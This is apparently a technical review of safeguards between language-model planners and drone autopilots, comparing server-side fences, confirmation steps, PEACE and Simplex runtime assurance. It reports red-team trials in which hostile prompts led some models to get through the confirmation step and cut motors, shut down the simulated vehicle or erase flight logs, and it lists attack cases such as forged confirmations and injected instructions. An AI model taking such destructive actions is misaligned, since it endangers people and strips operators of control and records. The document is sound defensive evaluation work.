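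The server's fence did the blocking. It refused each command before sending anything over MAVLink, so the trials provide no evidence about the fences in PX4 or ArduPilot. Both autopilots also refuse a single destination outside an active fence, and an operator who had enabled one would have had the same protection against this order. The server's copy is more valuable in three situations:

- The autopilot's fence is off, as it is on a new installation.
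- The planner uploads a mission to ArduPilot, which doesn't appear to compare it with the fence in advance. DroneServer checks whole missions before the upload.
- Copter refuses a target without returning an error. DroneServer names the rule that the command broke and suggests a remedy.

In the hospital mission, the models got their coordinates from Google Maps, and the server refused every hospital outside its fence. Ramos Silva and Burke had to widen the fence from 1 kilometre to 15 during the campaign because the hospitals the models reached were one to two kilometres away. If the fence is a circle, the wider one covers 225 times the area. A fence that size is much less likely to stop a planner with a wrong coordinate, and an operator whose drone has to reach distant places can't avoid this trade-off.

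### Twenty-nine attacks by the server's own authors

Ramos Silva and Burke also wrote 29 cases in which a script acts as a confused or hostile client. They specified the required outcome of each case before running it. The script connects to the running server, which is connected to a simulated ArduPilot drone, so its commands take the same route as a model's.

DroneServer produced the required outcome in all 29 cases. The cases include forged and expired confirmations, commands the client has no permission to send, targets outside the bounds and the fence, and text that resembles an injected instruction. Four cases require the server to allow a command, because otherwise a server that refused everything would get a perfect score.

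The result of 29 out of 29 is a good sign that the server does what its designers intended, but weak evidence that it would withstand someone else's attack. The people who designed the checks also chose the attacks, and they were unlikely to test a weakness they hadn't thought of. Six of the cases only confirm that defects found earlier by an automated review remain fixed. No outside person or organisation has tried to break the server. Ramos Silva and Burke make most of these criticisms themselves and write that the result is not "a security assurance".

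DroneServer had two tools that could cut the motors, but only one required confirmation. The authors discovered this only when GPT-5.2 used the other, the emergency stop, in a later simulated trial, and they have since fixed it. Classifying tools one at a time can leave the same physical action under two different rules, so an operator should first list the dangerous actions and then look for every tool that can cause them.

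### Confirmation and fixed bounds

Only the fixed bounds held every time. The confirmation step stopped accidental calls and invented codes, but models that persisted after reading a hostile prompt could complete the step. These models cut the motors and, in individual trials, shut down the simulated vehicle or erased its flight logs.

Of the eleven main configurations, only Grok 4.20 with its reasoning mode off carried out a destructive command, cutting the motors in all ten of its trials. The same model with reasoning on refused in all ten. Ramos Silva and Burke tried additional models only once per mission, and two of these, one with 4 billion parameters and another with 235 billion, also carried out the command, so a larger model doesn't guarantee safety. The Grok comparison involves a single model, so it doesn't show that reasoning modes make planners safer in general.

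The model can complete a confirmation step itself, but nothing it sends changes the value of a bound. Confirmation is still useful when the model has picked the wrong tool, because the server describes the consequences and gives the model a chance to reconsider. To protect against a manipulated model, a person has to give the approval over a separate channel, such as a button on a phone that the model can't operate. Ramos Silva and Burke propose a second step of this kind but haven't built or tested one.

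A server could instead put fixed bounds on some critical commands. It could reject commands to cut the motors above 2 metres, for instance, and leave that action to the safety pilot's radio. But then nobody could use the server to bring down a drone that was flying out of control towards people.

### What the checks cost

Across 80,551 calls in the main trials, the checks added a median delay of 0.12 milliseconds, and for 95% of calls the delay was no more than 0.21 milliseconds. Writing the log entry takes about a millisecond. A complete tool call took a median of 211 milliseconds on ArduPilot and 377 on PX4, so speed is no reason for an operator to leave out the checks.

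A refusal adds more delay than the checks themselves, because the model needs at least one further turn to respond. Even for the fastest hosted configuration, a turn takes about 5,000 times as long as the checks. The model may also fail to find an alternative. Among ordinary missions in which the server or the autopilot rejected a call, or a call failed for another reason, models completed 46 of 67 on ArduPilot (69%) and 39 of 74 on PX4 (53%). Four models recovered every time on ArduPilot, and neither version of Grok 4.20 ever did. These figures mix refusals with other errors, but they suggest that an operator should test how a model reacts to a refusal before relying on it for a long flight.

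### Flights in a cage

On 14 August 2026, Ramos Silva and Burke had language models fly two quadcopters, one running ArduPilot and the other PX4, in an outdoor netting cage 20 feet (6 metres) across. They set the server's fence just inside the net, with a ceiling of 3 metres and a speed limit of 2 metres per second.

While the ArduPilot drone was in the air, the server rejected a command to fly to a point 30 metres outside the fence. The drone stayed in place and later landed normally. On a second day of flying, the server rejected another target that the team hadn't planned as a test, and the model corrected its command in one turn.

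The team also gave a model the hostile prompt with a real drone connected. The model refused within ten seconds and the drone never armed. This was the right result, but it didn't test the server, because the model sent no command for the server to block.

In another task, models from five companies each had to roll an imaginary die, fly 1 metre in the direction it gave, and land. All five succeeded on both drones, although the ten combinations of model and drone took 20 attempts in total. Of the 27 scored trials with real drones, 25 passed. In the other two, the model gave up, once after the server had refused an unreachable target.

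These flights show that the refusals work on real aircraft over a real network. They provide less evidence about keeping a drone inside a field at normal speed. A drone that decelerates at 3 m/s² stops in 0.7 metres from 2 m/s, but needs 24 metres from 12 m/s. The net would also have caught a drone that the fence missed. There were too few flights to establish a failure rate.

### Changing a command instead of refusing it

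PEACE has a similar layer between the language model and the autopilot. According to Uysal and colleagues, if a target is outside the horizontal fence, PEACE aborts the tool call and returns the failure to the language model, which gets a limited number of chances to replan. If only the altitude is out of range, PEACE replaces the altitude value and continues. But a later passage in the paper lists altitude breaches among the actions that PEACE rejects, so anyone who uses the system should test which happens.

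Uysal and colleagues included eight safety violations among their 108 simulated prompts but published no success rates, so there is no result to compare with DroneServer's 62 blocked flights.

Replacing a number keeps the mission going, and it is harmless when someone has asked for a view from 65 metres and gets one from 60. But a replaced altitude doesn't count as a failed call, so PEACE doesn't consult the model again, and the rest of the plan continues from a height that the model didn't choose. Besides the collision with the mast described earlier, this can go wrong in several ways:

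- **Later steps are relative.** A plan says to climb to 70 metres and then descend by 50, which should leave the drone at 20. If the band ends at 60, the drone finishes at 10 metres. Near the 12-metre power line in the park, it would be 2 metres below the wires instead of 8 metres above them.
- **The height separates two drones.** One drone crosses a field at 60 metres while another crosses it at 70. A band that ends at 60 puts both at the same height.
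- **The number is a symptom of another mistake.** If a planner sends a height above sea level as a height above home, a refusal reveals the error. A replacement hides it, and the next number may be wrong by the same amount but inside the band.

A server can safely replace an out-of-range value with a permitted one only if moving towards the permitted range always reduces the danger and the model is told which value was used. Few flight commands meet the first condition in all circumstances. Even a lower speed, which shortens the stopping distance, can leave a drone with too little battery to get home. For altitude, the better default is to refuse the command and include the permitted range in the reply so that the model can choose again.

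If a check rejects the model's commands halfway through a mission and the model runs out of attempts, the drone is still in the air and has to hover, return or land. The operator should choose which in advance and check that the battery allows it.

Earlier versions of DroneServer sent commands that the model hadn't requested. Burke's *MAVLink MCP Server*, the project's guide from December 2025, describes a monitoring tool that automatically lands the drone once it is within 20 metres of its destination. A model that calls this tool for a progress report can therefore start a landing up to 20 metres from the chosen point. If the destination is a car park beside a road, the drone may land on the road.

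The same version won't let a model land the drone before it reaches its destination. But a drone with a failing battery may need to land 1 kilometre short, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies.

Burke also warns users not to use the server's original pause tool, which caused a crash from 25 metres during flight testing. Pausing a mission is a cautious choice, and nothing available to the model could have shown that the tool was dangerous, so the code between the model and the autopilot needs as much testing as the model's decisions.

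### Handing control to a simpler controller

When DroneServer refuses a command, the drone keeps doing what it was doing before. That is safe if it is hovering, but not if it is flying towards a building on an earlier command. Runtime assurance addresses this by letting a simple, verified controller take over from an untrusted one before the drone reaches a dangerous state.

The usual design is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which nobody has to prove safe, flies the drone most of the time. A second controller is slower or less capable but simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the drone's state and switches between the two controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design for systems with learned components because verifying such systems completely is not yet feasible.

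The decision module has to switch early enough. Suppose it checks the drone every Δ seconds. The advanced controller may fly straight at the boundary until the next check, and the safe controller then needs room to stop. With the simple braking formula, the module has to switch when the distance to the boundary is no more than

*v* × Δ + *v*² / 2*a*,

where *v* is the drone's maximum speed and *a* its deceleration. At 12 m/s, 3 m/s² and a check every 0.15 seconds, this gives 1.8 + 24, or about 26 metres. The drone then stops at the boundary, whereas an ordinary PX4 fence starts the braking there and the drone stops 24 metres beyond it. If the module had to wait 3 seconds for a language model's decision, the distance would grow to 60 metres, so the switch has to be ordinary software.

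Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built *SOTER*, a programming framework based on this idea, and tested it on a surveillance drone in simulation and on a real aircraft made by 3DR. The tests did not involve a language model. In one experiment, a drone flew repeatedly between four points under PX4's low-level controllers. At high speed it overshot the turns, and some of its paths ran into obstacles. PX4 was the untrusted component here, although it is usually the trusted one when a language model commands the drone.

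Desai and colleagues then added a safe controller and a decision module. After taking over, the safe controller brings the drone into a smaller region, well away from the boundary, before the advanced controller resumes. Without that extra distance, control could alternate between the two every fraction of a second. Desai and colleagues report that the protected system kept the drone safe even with unsafe third-party controllers and deliberately inserted bugs. A similar module lands the drone before its battery runs out.

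The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Someone has verified the safe controller and the decision module.
- The position estimate is accurate to within a known error.
- In the surveillance example, all obstacles are stationary and on the drone's map.
- That example also has no wind.

Outdoor flights often break the last two. A controller verified in still air couldn't have held the Melbourne drones in place, because their motors were already at full power.

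The safe controller also needs a manoeuvre that is safe wherever the drone is. The choice is fairly clear for a fighter aircraft about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the backup in Auto GCAS, an automatic system that prevents such crashes, as a preset roll followed by a pull upwards. For a drone near people, hovering, returning and landing can each be the wrong choice, as earlier examples showed, so even a verified controller could reliably carry out the wrong manoeuvre.

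Verifying the backup controller in advance takes a lot of work. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation, which don't require knowing how either controller works inside. They prove that the design is safe and apply it to neural networks that keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding but sometimes output unsafe commands. The design would suit a language model, whose internal workings are just as hard to verify. The drone would still need a reliable position estimate and a correct map of what to avoid.

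An operator can borrow part of the idea without a formal proof. A conventional program would treat the language model's route as untrusted and check it against a map of obstacles. If the route failed this check, the drone would hover at a point already known to be clear. This is much weaker than verified runtime assurance, but it defines what the drone does when a command is refused.

### Two fences that share one position

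If an operator sets the same fence in both the bridge server and the autopilot, the two cover different failures. The server can return a reason for a refusal and check a mission before ArduPilot receives it. The autopilot's fence still works if the server crashes, if another program sends the command, or if wind pushes the drone across the boundary. If the planner switched off the autopilot's fence, the server's would still apply.

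The benefit is smaller than it looks because both fences usually rely on the autopilot's position estimate. Suppose each fence fails for reasons of its own in 1 out of 100 dangerous situations, and in 1 out of 1,000 the position is wrong enough to defeat both. These numbers are only for illustration. One fence then fails about 110 times in 10,000. If *p* is the chance of a separate failure and *c* the chance of a shared one, the chance that two fences both fail is

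*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*² = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

or 11 times in 10,000. That is a tenfold improvement, but a third fence would reduce the figure only to 10. At that point, a second source of position is worth far more than another copy of the boundary.

Runtime assurance has the same weakness. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a version of Simplex in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. If a wrong position reading leads the planner to send the drone into an exclusion area, the safe controller may not steer it out, because it receives the same wrong reading.

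CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reports, describes a flight in which a backup controller helped when a geofence couldn't. A person was flying the drone, without a language model. The drone couldn't get a satellite signal, so the crew couldn't apply their geofence. The pilot went ahead because there were several ways to trigger the drone's flight termination system. When he later switched to automatic mode, the drone climbed and veered left. His first attempt to terminate the flight failed, but the backup controller worked. A duplicate geofence wouldn't have helped because it would also have needed a satellite signal, whereas a person could trigger the backup controller without knowing the drone's exact position.

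The server's fence and the autopilot's fence can also end up covering different areas. Suppose each is a circle with a radius of 100 metres, and the server keeps its circle centred on the first launch point. The drone lands 80 metres to the east and arms again, which moves the autopilot's home position and its circle. If the planner then requests a point 90 metres west of the first launch point, the server accepts it, but the autopilot rejects it because it is 170 metres from the new home. To the east, the server rejects points that the autopilot would allow. The drone can fly only where the two circles overlap, and the planner may receive contradictory explanations for the rejections.

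Disagreement between the server and the autopilot is more serious once the drone is in the air. During a managed mission, DroneServer orders the drone to return home if it breaches the server's fence. If the operator has configured PX4 to land instead because the way home crosses a crowd, the server's order could cancel the landing and send the drone over the crowd. A refusal can be just as harmful, as in the hospital trial, where a model's own fence blocked the way home.

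Most operators are better off keeping both fences, provided the fences have different jobs. The server should refuse targets outside a boundary set some distance inside the autopilot's fence, and the autopilot should handle breaches. Before each takeoff, the server should also read the autopilot's fence and home position, and refuse to arm the drone if the server's boundary doesn't lie inside that fence. The margin between the two can be small for single destinations, because the drone slows down as it arrives, but the margin has to cover the full stopping distance if a program streams velocities.

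### What the checks catch inside the fence

The next table shows how each of the three designs would handle dangerous commands that break no fence or ceiling. The entries for runtime assurance are based on the rules in Desai and colleagues' surveillance example, which cover obstacles and the battery.

| Command | DroneServer | PEACE | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the motors at 60 m | Requires confirmation, which a model can complete | No rule described | Not covered |
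| Travel before the climb is complete | Prevented if the model waits for the takeoff call, which ends after the climb | Runs the steps in order | Avoids trees that are on the map |
| Continue with a nearly empty battery | Returns or lands during managed missions | No rule described | Lands in time |
| Fly through the power line | Not caught | Not caught | Avoids wires that are on the map |
| Hover over the crowd, land on the road or hold in the approach path | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

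DroneServer is best at catching commands that are wrong for the drone's current state, because it receives that state in the telemetry. It is worse at catching bad sequences of commands that are each acceptable on their own. Unlike the takeoff call, the call that sends the drone to a new point doesn't wait for the movement to finish, so a model can still order a landing before the drone arrives.

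Simple rules could make the last row partly checkable. A server could accept an ordinary landing only at places the operator approved, which would rule out the road but still allow emergency landings. It could also use its own clock to limit how long the drone may hover anywhere else, and move the drone to an approved holding point when the time runs out. This limit would shorten a hover over the crowd or in the approach path, but the drone could still be there when a motor fails or a plane arrives.
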